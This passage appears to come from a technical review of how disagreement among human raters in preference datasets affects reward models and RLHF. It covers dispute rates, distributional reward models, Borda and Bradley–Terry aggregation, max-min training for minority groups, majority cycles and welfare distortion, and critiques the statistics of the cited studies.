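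The same idea works for camps. We can find the two central rankings from everyone's first answers, then see which one each rater's second ranking is closer to. Members of real camps should mostly fall on the same side again, while careless raters will fall on either side. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the simulation test.

Without repeat labels, researchers need other evidence to tell real disagreements from mistakes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied social media posts that three people each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. They acknowledge that a two-to-one split could come from one person misreading the post. But the labelers had highlighted the words behind their decisions, and when two people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, their highlighted words overlapped substantially 73% of the time.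 This suggests that many had read the same words and judged them differently, though it doesn't show that they would give the same labels again.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also say judging an individual rater's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is easy for a contractor with 2,000 items but would nearly double the work for someone who ranks 20 prompts. A study with a thousand such volunteers could instead have each person repeat one prompt, which would be enough to estimate the group's stability but not to screen individuals.

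Repeating questions to check raters' stability has drawbacks besides cost. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more stable than they are. Waiting a week or two helps, but by then some will have changed their minds for good reasons. Others have a real but weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks X three times in four can still provide useful training data. Removing everyone who wavers would leave a panel of people with firm views, who may not represent the rest. The paper says it is still an open question whether filtering or down-weighting unstable raters produces better reward models.

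Repeated answers are the most direct evidence of how noisy a rater is. Some researchers would rather build a better noise model into the reward model than collect repeats, but a noise model still has to be trained on some evidence of that noise. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a single noise term also treats a rater with no opinion the same as one who is sensitive to wording, although the first calls for discarding the answer and the second for improving the question.

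Repeat ratings can't show why consistent raters disagree with each other. One rater may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass every consistency check and could end up in different camps, even if they would agree once the instructions defined the word. Interviewing a few raters from each camp about how they understood the question would help explain the disagreement.

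## How do raters disagree in real preference data?

Researchers have mostly used simpler measures than A and P to study disagreement in feedback data. They have counted how often panels split, looked for the reasons why, and tested what reward models do when people disagree. They found plenty of disagreement but little sign of two opposed camps, although most of the studies could not have detected them.

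### How often panels split, and over what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a comparison as disputed if some raters preferred one response and others preferred the other, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, raters disputed 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

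These rates don't prove that raters hold different views, because raters with the same values can still disagree by making mistakes. InstructGPT's raters, for example, could have reached their rate of agreement if each had independently found the right answer 84% of the time. Panels of four such raters would split on half of all comparisons, and panels of three on 40%. Because larger panels split more often, the rates aren't comparable between datasets with different panel sizes.

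The disputed examples themselves are better evidence. The researchers drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed comparisons in each dataset. Three of them then labeled 50 new comparisons from each, and a comparison could have several causes. The most common were these:

| What the raters seemed to disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
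| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| The meaning of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Refusals also caused many disputes in MultiPref, where 20% of the examples involved two different ways of refusing, but very few in HelpSteer2.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste or unclear requests rather than careless rating. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the examples. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so a difference in length is only a possible cause of disagreement. Counting the same differences in comparisons where raters agreed would help show which ones divide people. The samples are also small, so a share of 38% among 50 comparisons has a margin of error of about 13 percentage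 points.

If the list of causes is roughly right, it suggests that raters are more diverse than polarized. If raters lean one way or the other on length, format, difficulty and style, and these four tastes are unrelated, there would be 16 kinds of rater and no obvious pair of camps. Two camps could still form if raters who like short answers also tend to like plain paragraphs and simple language.

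MultiPref could help show whether raters fall into camps or along a spectrum, because its 189 raters labeled about 225 comparisons each. A researcher could estimate how often each rater chose the longer response, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Two separate peaks in the distribution of these shares would suggest camps over length, while a single peak would suggest a spectrum. Repeating this for format and difficulty would show whether the same raters group together each time.

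### What reward models do with disputed comparisons

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. They trained several reward models from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and tested each on 500 comparisons it had not seen. For one model, they merged each HelpSteer2 panel's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, and trained the model to predict the result.

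| Comparisons in the test | Average gap between the two predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better response | 1.57 |
| Raters disagreed | 1.22 |
| Raters disagreed strongly | 1.34 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap for disputed comparisons is about midway between the gaps for clear preferences and for ties. It is larger when raters disagree strongly, but it would need to be smaller to be a useful warning sign. Training on every individual label instead of the merged ones made the model less decisive overall, but the researchers report that it still treated disputed comparisons much like undisputed ones.

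They then tested whether a reward model can be used to find disputes, measuring performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one comparison is picked at random from those on which raters strongly disagreed and another from those on which they agreed, AUROC is the chance that the detector scores the first as more disputed. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

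The natural way to detect disagreement with an ordinary reward model is to look for a small gap between its scores for two responses. This did slightly worse than guessing, with AUROC values from 0.40 to 0.49 across the models and datasets. Two of the models were large, highly rated ones from outside the study, so the poor results weren't due only to the small size of Llama 3 8B.

The researchers instead propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average score and a standard deviation for each response. It uses these to predict what share of raters will strongly prefer either response, slightly prefer it or call a tie, and is trained to bring those shares close to the real ones. It flags a comparison as likely to be disputed if the averages are close and the standard deviations are large. A second version, used only for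 HelpSteer2, predicts what share of raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags a response as divisive if the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s is high.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
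| Average and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Share of each score | – | 0.648 | – | 65.9% |

The distributional models detect disputes better with little or no loss of accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the response a rater preferred. The researchers report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC, but this is measured from a starting point below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The best results beat guessing by 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2.

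That is a weak detector. If its scores follow bell curves and a developer flags the 10% of MultiPref comparisons that look most disputed, roughly 20% of the flagged comparisons would be strongly disputed, compared with 11% of comparisons picked at random. The detector might help a developer decide where to collect more labels, but it couldn't replace having several raters.

Language models that compare responses, which developers often use in place of people, have the same problem. The judge that the researchers tested picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref comparisons on which raters agreed and in 76.0% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When raters were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. A developer who relies on such a judge can therefore side with some raters over others without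 noticing.

### Are reward models worse when people disagree?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each item to study disagreement more closely, far more than most datasets have. Raters scored 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story or a slogan, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then used rank correlation to measure how similarly the average human scores and the scores from six leading reward models ordered the responses.

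Across all 750 responses, the average correlation for the six models was 0.330. The researchers then ranked the responses by several measures of disagreement and looked only at the most disputed ones. Two of the measures gave very different results.

| Responses | Ranked by entropy | Ranked by share of raters outside the most common score |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| 120 most disputed | 0.292 | 0.363 |
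| 90 most disputed | 0.228 | 0.377 |
| 60 most disputed | 0.175 | 0.322 |
| 30 most disputed | −0.073 | 0.378 |

Entropy measures how evenly the ratings spread over the five possible scores. When responses are ranked by entropy, the reward models' scores stop correlating with human judgment on the most disputed ones. The correlation shows no such decline when responses are ranked by how many raters gave something other than the most common score. It dips slightly for the 60 most disputed responses and is otherwise higher than for all 750. Jiang and colleagues write that their findings hold across the different measures, but the results for this second measure contradict that.

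Much of the decline under entropy may be a side effect of how the responses were selected. Entropy is highest when ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, which gives an average of 3. The responses with the highest entropy therefore tend to have similar average scores, and any model would struggle to rank them correctly. The averages are also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.28 for 25 ratings spread that widely. Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers kept the 40% of responses with the closest average scores, whether or not raters disagreed about them, the correlation fell to 0.096.

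The same problem affects the study's 500 comparisons between two responses. The reward model that best matched human preferences had a correlation with them of 0.404 on all 500 comparisons and 0.169 on the 325 most disputed. A comparison is most disputed when the vote is nearly even, so there is little overall preference for a model to match.

Entropy also doesn't reliably identify opposing camps. If half the raters give a response a 1 and the other half a 5, the entropy is 1 bit. If they divide equally between 3, 4 and 5, it is 1.58 bits, and if they spread evenly over all five scores, it is 2.32 bits, so the most polarized response has the lowest entropy. Multiplying the share of 1s by the share of 5s, as in the detector for HelpSteer2, works better here. The product is 0.25 for the two camps, 0 for the split between 3, 4 and 5, and 0.04 for the even spread. But it is calculated for one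 response at a time, so it can't show whether the same people give the low scores each time. With 15 responses per prompt, this design would suit both A and P if the same 25 people rated all 15.

### Experts and crowd workers

Raters may split into camps by background. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' answer differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another set of human judgments, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons selected in the same way.

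The observed 9.2% doesn't require any difference between experts and crowd workers, because panels of two can be unanimous on opposite sides by chance. If every rater in both groups independently picked the more popular response 80% of the time, the panels would choose opposite winners in about 11% of the cases where both were unanimous.

A fairer test would use all the comparisons that split the raters two against two. Four people can form two pairs in three ways, and only one of these puts the experts together. If experts and crowd workers are interchangeable, about a third of these splits should set the experts against the crowd workers. A much higher share would be evidence that the two groups differ.

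Jha also used each group's labels to rank the six language models that had written the responses. The two rankings were identical (tau = 1.00), as were the two rankings of the six models in MT-Bench. Individual labels often differed, but in MultiPref each model's win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, so most of the differences canceled out.

A high tau between merged rankings is weak evidence of agreement between raters. If 60% of experts rank four models A, B, C, D and the other 40% rank them in reverse, and crowd workers divide in the same proportions, the majority in both groups ranks the models A, B, C, D, so the merged rankings have a tau of 1. But the average tau between one expert and one crowd worker is only 0.04, and P is 0.8 within each group. Comparing merged rankings from two halves of a rater pool can't reveal camps that are equally common in both halves.

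The merged ranking was less stable when models had closer win rates. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, while the gaps between neighboring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position 28% of the time. With ten models over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance is 86%, and with twenty it is almost 100%.

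An AI judge's measured agreement with people also depends partly on which people the developer hired. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, for reasons that are unclear.

### A spread of values across five countries

The Community Alignment survey of 15,000 people was more likely to find camps because its prompts addressed known differences in values. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

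Zhang, Milli and colleagues focused on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression, or individual autonomy. Each relevant prompt had two opposed responses, a balanced one, and an ordinary one from Llama that the researchers excluded from their main analysis.

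The overall distribution of people's average scores had a single peak near the balanced position, but many people in every country fell clearly on one side or the other of both dimensions. This looks like a spectrum with most people near the middle rather than two separate groups.

How strongly it counts against them depends on how many choices each average includes. Each person saw 20 prompts, and about 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so if these were divided equally, each person made around seven choices on each dimension. Suppose there were two camps of equal size, one choosing the traditional response 80% of the time and the other 20%, with nobody choosing the balanced one. The camps' averages would be 0.6 apart, and random variation in seven choices would give each person's average a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the survey would show two obvious peaks.

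If the camps instead chose the traditional response 65% and 35% of the time, their averages would be 0.3 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.18 within each camp. Two equal bell curves form two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, which here is 0.36, so these camps would appear as a single peak. The survey therefore makes sharply opposed camps unlikely, but not moderately opposed ones.

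Random variation also exaggerates how much people differ. If everyone chose at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, their averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would appear firmly traditional. Comparing each person's average on half of their prompts with their average on the other half would show how much of the spread is stable.

Averaging across topics can also hide conflict. Someone who prefers traditional advice about marriage and secular advice about medicine gets the same average score as someone who always prefers a balanced response. Raters could be sharply divided over a few prompts while their average scores still form a single peak.

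### Disagreement depends on the responses offered

Raters can disagree only about the responses they see. Developers usually get these by sampling several times from one model, or from several models, with some randomness in word choice. The responses may differ in wording but express much the same values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured this with 21 language models and the survey's prompts. When they sampled four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models. For survival values, the figure was 30%. They then prompted a model to write all four responses at once with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't name specific values. Another language model classified the responses, and its labels matched the researchers' labels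 80% to 91% of the time on the survey responses.

Jiang and colleagues found similar uniformity without looking at values. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while randomly paired responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were almost as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, when asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The comparison with random pairs exaggerates this uniformity, because any two sensible answers to the same question will have something in common. Still, using several models may add less variety than developers expect.

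This could have a large effect on both indices. For example, half of a population might strongly prefer traditional responses and the other half secular ones, while everyone agrees about clarity. If all four responses are secular, people rank them by clarity, so A is 1 and P is 0. If one of the four is traditional instead, half the people put it first and the other half put it last, so they disagree on three of the six pairs, and A and P are both 0.5. With two traditional and two secular responses, A is 0.33 and P is 0.67, even though the population hasn't changed.

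If 15% of prompts have one traditional response and the rest have none, the average P for this population would be 0.075. If 60% have one, the average would be 0.30. Polarization would appear to rise fourfold only because the developer changed how the responses were generated.

The same lack of variety limits what a model can learn. Zhang, Milli and their coauthors took prompts from PRISM, had an AI judge pick the response that best matched a chosen value, such as tradition, and trained models on these choices. When the responses were sampled in the usual way, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. When one model had written the responses to be diverse, the fine-tuned models did better around 70% to 90% of the time. Ordinary samples from 21 different models did not solve the problem. The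 judge was imperfect, but every condition used the same one, so the comparison is fair evidence that response variety matters.

Developers need not always use the most varied responses they can. A P calculated from deliberately contrasting responses shows how far people's values could divide them, but the disagreement may have little practical effect if the model will rarely produce one of those responses. Ordinary samples show how far people disagree about what the model already tends to write, but may miss values its responses rarely reflect. Developers should therefore report how they generated the responses along with A and P, and ideally compute both indices for each kind of response.

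### Preferring one response without rejecting the other

Raters can disagree about which response is best without objecting to the alternatives. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. Some people date it to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Someone who chooses one date may still consider the other reasonable.

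The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on contested local subjects, including religion, language and government. Each prompt had three responses and three raters. The raters marked each response as acceptable or not, rather than ranking the three. On 85 of the prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three raters accepted two or more responses. The researchers call the extra responses a "hidden consensus", because a method that keeps only one winner would discard them.

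The 79% figure adds nothing to the simpler finding that raters accepted most of what they saw. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted each response independently with a probability of 65%, whatever its content, two or more responses would still have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority gives a similar result. All three raters accepted the same two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

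The paper also argues that keeping only each prompt's winner distorts which responses seem popular. The first response won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, even though the second received slightly more acceptances in total. But on 44 of the prompts, responses tied for the most acceptances, so the first response's lead may come mainly from how the researchers broke ties.

In 70% of cases, a rater accepted at least two of the three responses to a prompt, which is an important finding if it holds more widely. Some of this tolerance may come from the responses themselves. The researchers asked three different models to agree with the prompt, disagree with it or give a balanced view, but on sensitive subjects the models often gave cautious answers instead. Raters also differed in strictness, with averages ranging from 1.33 to 2.69 accepted responses per prompt. With 20 participants and only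 three on each prompt, the study can't show how common such tolerance is or whether the people who reject a response form a distinct group.

Chua and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose can make them appear to agree on one best response. A forced ranking can also make raters look divided when they would accept each other's favorites. If half the raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Y, X, Z, then A is 0.67 and P is 0.33. The rankings, and so both indices, are the same whether everyone accepts both X and Y with only a mild preference between them or each half accepts only its own favorite. A model that produces X is acceptable to the whole group in the first case but unacceptable to half of it in the second.

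For the question about eating beef, the two central rankings differed only in whether A or B came first. These rankings alone don't show whether the raters who preferred the balanced answer would have objected to the defense of personal freedom. Asking raters to rank all the responses and also mark which ones are acceptable would distinguish a difference in taste from a real conflict, but it requires one extra judgment per response.

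## When does disagreement make a single reward model misleading?

Even a modest split among raters can lead a reward model to rank two responses in the opposite order from the one most raters prefer. In the earlier example, six of ten raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other four rank them Y, Z, X. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to an equal number of comparisons of each pair gives scores of about 0.31 for Y, 0 for X and −1.24 for Z.

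| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 60% | 42% |
| X and Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y and Z | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, but 60% actually prefer X. More data would not help, because these scores are already the best fit to the exact preference shares.

### Why the scores follow the Borda order

A Bradley–Terry model fits best when each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, because if the predicted total were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit. X wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons per rater, and the model predicts 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2. For Y, both totals are 1.4. A higher score means more predicted wins against every opponent, so the response with the most actual wins must get the highest score. Y has the highest average number of wins per rater, which is its Borda score, so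 it ranks first.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Shirali and colleagues adapt it to direct preference optimization. The result assumes many comparisons and a model that can give every response its own score.

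A response's Borda score also depends on which responses it is compared with. If the developer samples some responses more often than others, wins against the common ones count for more. For these ten raters, Y scores above X only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If Z is rarer than that, X comes first, even though the raters' opinions are the same. Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If the sample contains four slightly different wordings of X, plus Y and Z, then Z is only one response in six, so X scores above Y. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

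Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal trained model writes a response with probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to write X, Y or Z and λ is 0.1, the gap of 0.31 makes Y about 22 times as likely as X. The trained model then writes Y about 96% of the time, even though six of the ten raters would rather have X.

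### Is the compromise a mistake?

There is a reasonable case for Y, because every rater puts it first or second, while four of the ten put X last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the usual virtue of the Borda rule, which rewards broad acceptability and marks down divisive responses. The usual criticism is that the rule favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. X is also the first choice of a majority, which would be enough to win most elections.

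Rankings alone can't show which option has the highest average value, because they don't record how strongly each rater prefers one option to another. Suppose the six raters value X at 1, Y at 0.9 and Z at 0, while the four value Y at 1, Z at 0.9 and X at 0. Y is then worth 0.94 on average and X only 0.6. If the six instead value Y at only 0.1, and the four value Z at 0.95 and X at 0.9, every rater's ranking stays the same, but X is now worth 0.96 on average and Y only 0.46.

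Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the compromise has the highest Borda score but is the wrong choice by average value. A third of raters strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 4/3, while medium ones have an average value of 1. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, but strong optimization could still magnify this small lead.

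They found a similar conflict using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four possible answers. The Borda rule ranked the third answer highest, although it was only the second or third preference of each group, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons was enough to change the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question, and people were describing their own plans rather than choosing something for everyone, so the example doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in feedback data.

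### Different camps, same scores

The fit uses only the vote shares on each pair, so, like A, it can't reveal camps. Consider two groups of eight raters:

- In the first, six rank the responses X, Y, Z and two rank them Z, Y, X.
- In the second, four rank them X, Y, Z, and the other four each give a different ranking: Y, X, Z; X, Z, Y; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y.

In both groups, 75% prefer X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z and 75% prefer X to Z. A Bradley–Terry model gives X, Y and Z the same scores in both groups, about 0.76, 0 and −0.76, and matches 75% of the judgments. But P is 0.5 for the first group and 0.17 for the second. Two reward models, with each rater assigned the one that fits better, would match every judgment in the first group but only 83% in the second.

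This is also why the opposed halves and the random rankings in the first section led to the same scores. A developer who sees nearly equal scores can't tell whether the responses are equally good or whether half the raters would object to each of them. A large gap between scores doesn't show that raters agree either, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that real reward models don't reliably produce small gaps on disputed comparisons.

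P therefore doesn't help predict what a single reward model will learn, and the fitted scores can't show what a second model would add.

### What small groups lose

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on what a group loses by sharing a reward model with others. It rests on simple averaging. Suppose a group with 20% of the raters prefers blunt answers 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers them 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. This is 48 percentage points from the small group's rate but only 12 from the large group's. With two groups, the pooled rate always differs from a group's own rate by

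ε(1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the raters and ε is the difference between the two groups' rates.

The researchers carry this difference over to the scores and then to the trained model. They prove that a group loses at least a constant times ε(1 − η) compared with having a model trained only on its own preferences. The constant shrinks as the penalty for leaving the starting model grows, because all the trained models then stay close together. With more than two groups, ε measures how much farther the group is from some reference group than any other group is.

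The printed bound looks too strong when differences are small. The proof sketch squares the gap between the shared reward and the group's own reward, which gives ε²(1 − η)², but the theorem has no squares. Either way, the bound rises as the group shrinks. The proof also requires one Bradley–Terry reward to describe the pooled preferences exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that this isn't generally possible when raters follow different Bradley–Terry models, and the ten raters' scores above show how far off the best fit can be.

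Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, but it is unsurprising. If two groups would each be best served by a different model, no single model can be best for both, however the developer trains it. The theorem's dependence on group size is more useful. For a wholly opposed minority with a share q of the raters, P is 2q, so it approaches 0 as the group gets smaller. Meanwhile, 1 − q approaches 1, so the bound on the group's loss approaches its maximum. P can therefore be low even when a few people are served very badly.

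Their experiments show the effect of group size. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on various mixtures of the groups' data. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
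| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 10 to 1, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss. A developer who checked only overall accuracy on data with the same mixture would see 68.9%, slightly higher than when the groups were equal.

The researchers propose a method with two stages. They start with two reward models and assign each rater to the model that better explains that rater's comparisons. They then retrain each model on its own raters' comparisons and repeat. This resembles the search for two central rankings and likewise needs several comparisons from each rater. In their tests, every simulated rater was in the right group after four rounds. In the second stage, they train one language model. At each step they check which group's reward is lowest and adjust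 the language model to raise it, hence the name "max-min".

The researchers compared the results with Tulu 2, the open model they started from. A language model trained on a single reward from 10-to-1 data beat Tulu 2 only about 45% of the time by the minority's standards, on all three sets of preferences. The max-min model won between 55.6% and 60% of the time by the second group's standards. But the researchers seem to have trained the max-min model on evenly mixed groups, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on a single reward from the same even mixture, which won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the time. The max-min model's gain over that model was about 2, 3 and 8 percentage points on the three sets, measured on only 50 prompts. The experiments are good evidence that pooling preferences can hurt a minority, but weaker evidence that max-min training solves the problem.

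A deeper problem with max-min training is that it has to compare the groups' rewards to find out which group is worse off, but raters' comparisons don't determine a zero point for either group's reward. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave every predicted choice unchanged, yet it could change which group looks worse off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this kind of ambiguity. Anyone who uses the max-min method therefore has to choose a zero point by some other means.

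### Strong and weak preferences

Averages avoid the zero-point problem, but anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward either. Suppose 20% of raters value response X at 1 and Y at 0, while 80% value X at 0 and Y at 0.1. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter β of 5, so the gaps inside σ are 5 and 0.5. The share of votes for X is

0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5) = 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 0.50.

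The vote is even, although X is worth 0.20 on average and Y only 0.08. The vote would also be even if everyone were indifferent. Swapping X and Y in the example gives a third population, where Y is worth more but the vote is still even. No amount of anonymous data can distinguish these three populations.

This happens because σ flattens out. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the chance of choosing X only about four times as far from 50%. If the chance rose linearly with the difference in value, we could calculate the average difference from the vote shares.

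Collecting several comparisons from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of opinions in a population. A developer could then aim for the highest average or for something more egalitarian. Shirali and colleagues use paired labels to approximately correct direct preference optimization. In a more demanding setup, where every type of rater judges every comparison, they found a loss function that leads to the right answer with enough data. It uses only the comparisons on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss function with this guarantee can use the rest. A developer who wants to use the disagreements has to train separate reward models first.

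*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies the same problem through the effect of giving one rater's comparison slightly more weight in the training data. After standard RLHF, the extra weight would raise average welfare for some comparisons and lower it for others, and these effects cancel out only on average. If the model had maximized average welfare, changing the weight of any single comparison would have no such effect.

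### Cycles and voting axioms

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, when there are no tied votes, a set of scores can agree with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. They also report that about 6% of populations have a cycle if every way of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses is equally likely. When raters rank at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The same holds if some responses tend to rank higher than others, as long as the differences in their appeal stay within fixed limits.

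Cycles are probably less of a problem for reward models than this suggests. Real raters don't rank at random, and if their tastes vary along a single scale, such as the ideal length of an answer, a cycle can't arise. Even when a cycle arises, it may do little harm. If all three of its majorities are 51%, overriding one of them contradicts 51% of raters on that pair instead of 49%. Comparing κ1 with the value that A implies, as described earlier, measures this harm directly.

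A reward model can also misrepresent raters whose majority preferences contain no cycle. The ten raters' majorities contain no cycle, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for X, Y and Z would agree with all of them. The Bradley–Terry fit produces different scores because it matches the vote shares as closely as possible, not just the winner of each pair.

The fit to the ten raters violates three axioms from voting theory. A voting rule should arguably choose any response that a majority ranks first, choose any response that beats every other head to head, and follow the pairwise majorities whenever they form a consistent order.

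A reward model can also contradict a preference that every rater shares. This can't happen if the model can score each response separately, but real reward models use the same parameters for all responses. Suppose a reward model can score responses only by their length. Response A has 100 words, B has 110 words and an obvious error, and C is an excellent answer with 300 words. Every rater ranks them C, A, B. The best fit gives longer responses higher scores, because this gets both comparisons with C right, but it also scores B above A. Halpern and colleagues credit Ge and others with proving in 2024 that such failures can occur when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to richer models. Large reward models can use much more than length, so the failure should be rarer in practice. But in this example the agreement index A is 1 and the polarization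 index P is 0, so neither would reveal the problem.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by the same five researchers as the impossibility result on cycles, defends RLHF. Developers usually have just one person judge each pair of responses, so every vote is 1 to 0. The paper proves that the reward model then ranks first any response that beats all the others, and follows the majorities whenever they form a consistent order.

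The theorem is correct about the labels, but each "majority" is now one person. Suppose a developer picks one of the ten raters at random for each pair, independently:

| Labels collected | Chance | Response with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y and Z | 36% | X |
| Y beats X | 40% | Y |
| X beats Y, but Z beats X | 24% | None, because the labels form a cycle |

The reward model would fit the labels accurately but rank the majority's favorite first only 36% of the time. Real reward models also learn from many similar prompts labeled by different people, so their scores probably reflect something closer to the pooled shares, which again give the Borda order.

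Xiao and colleagues also suggest a small change for developers who collect several labels per pair, which is to take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the result. This ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is known as Copeland's rule, and for the ten raters it gives the order X, Y, Z. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already merge labels in this way, so whether X or Y comes first may depend on a routine step in preparing the data. However, a 51% majority then counts the same as a unanimous vote, so the scores contain even less information about disagreement than before.

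### How much welfare can be lost?

Failing an axiom may not matter much to users. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead measures how much average value a method can lose. It assumes that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a Bradley–Terry model with reliability β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method could deliver as little as half the achievable average value.

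Some distortion is unavoidable. The earlier example with the even vote shows why, if we add many more responses that are just like Y. Every vote is then even, so no method can pick out X, and nearly any guess will produce something worth 0.08 instead of 0.20, a loss by a factor of 2.5. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

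For RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model, distortion is at most the square of this number.

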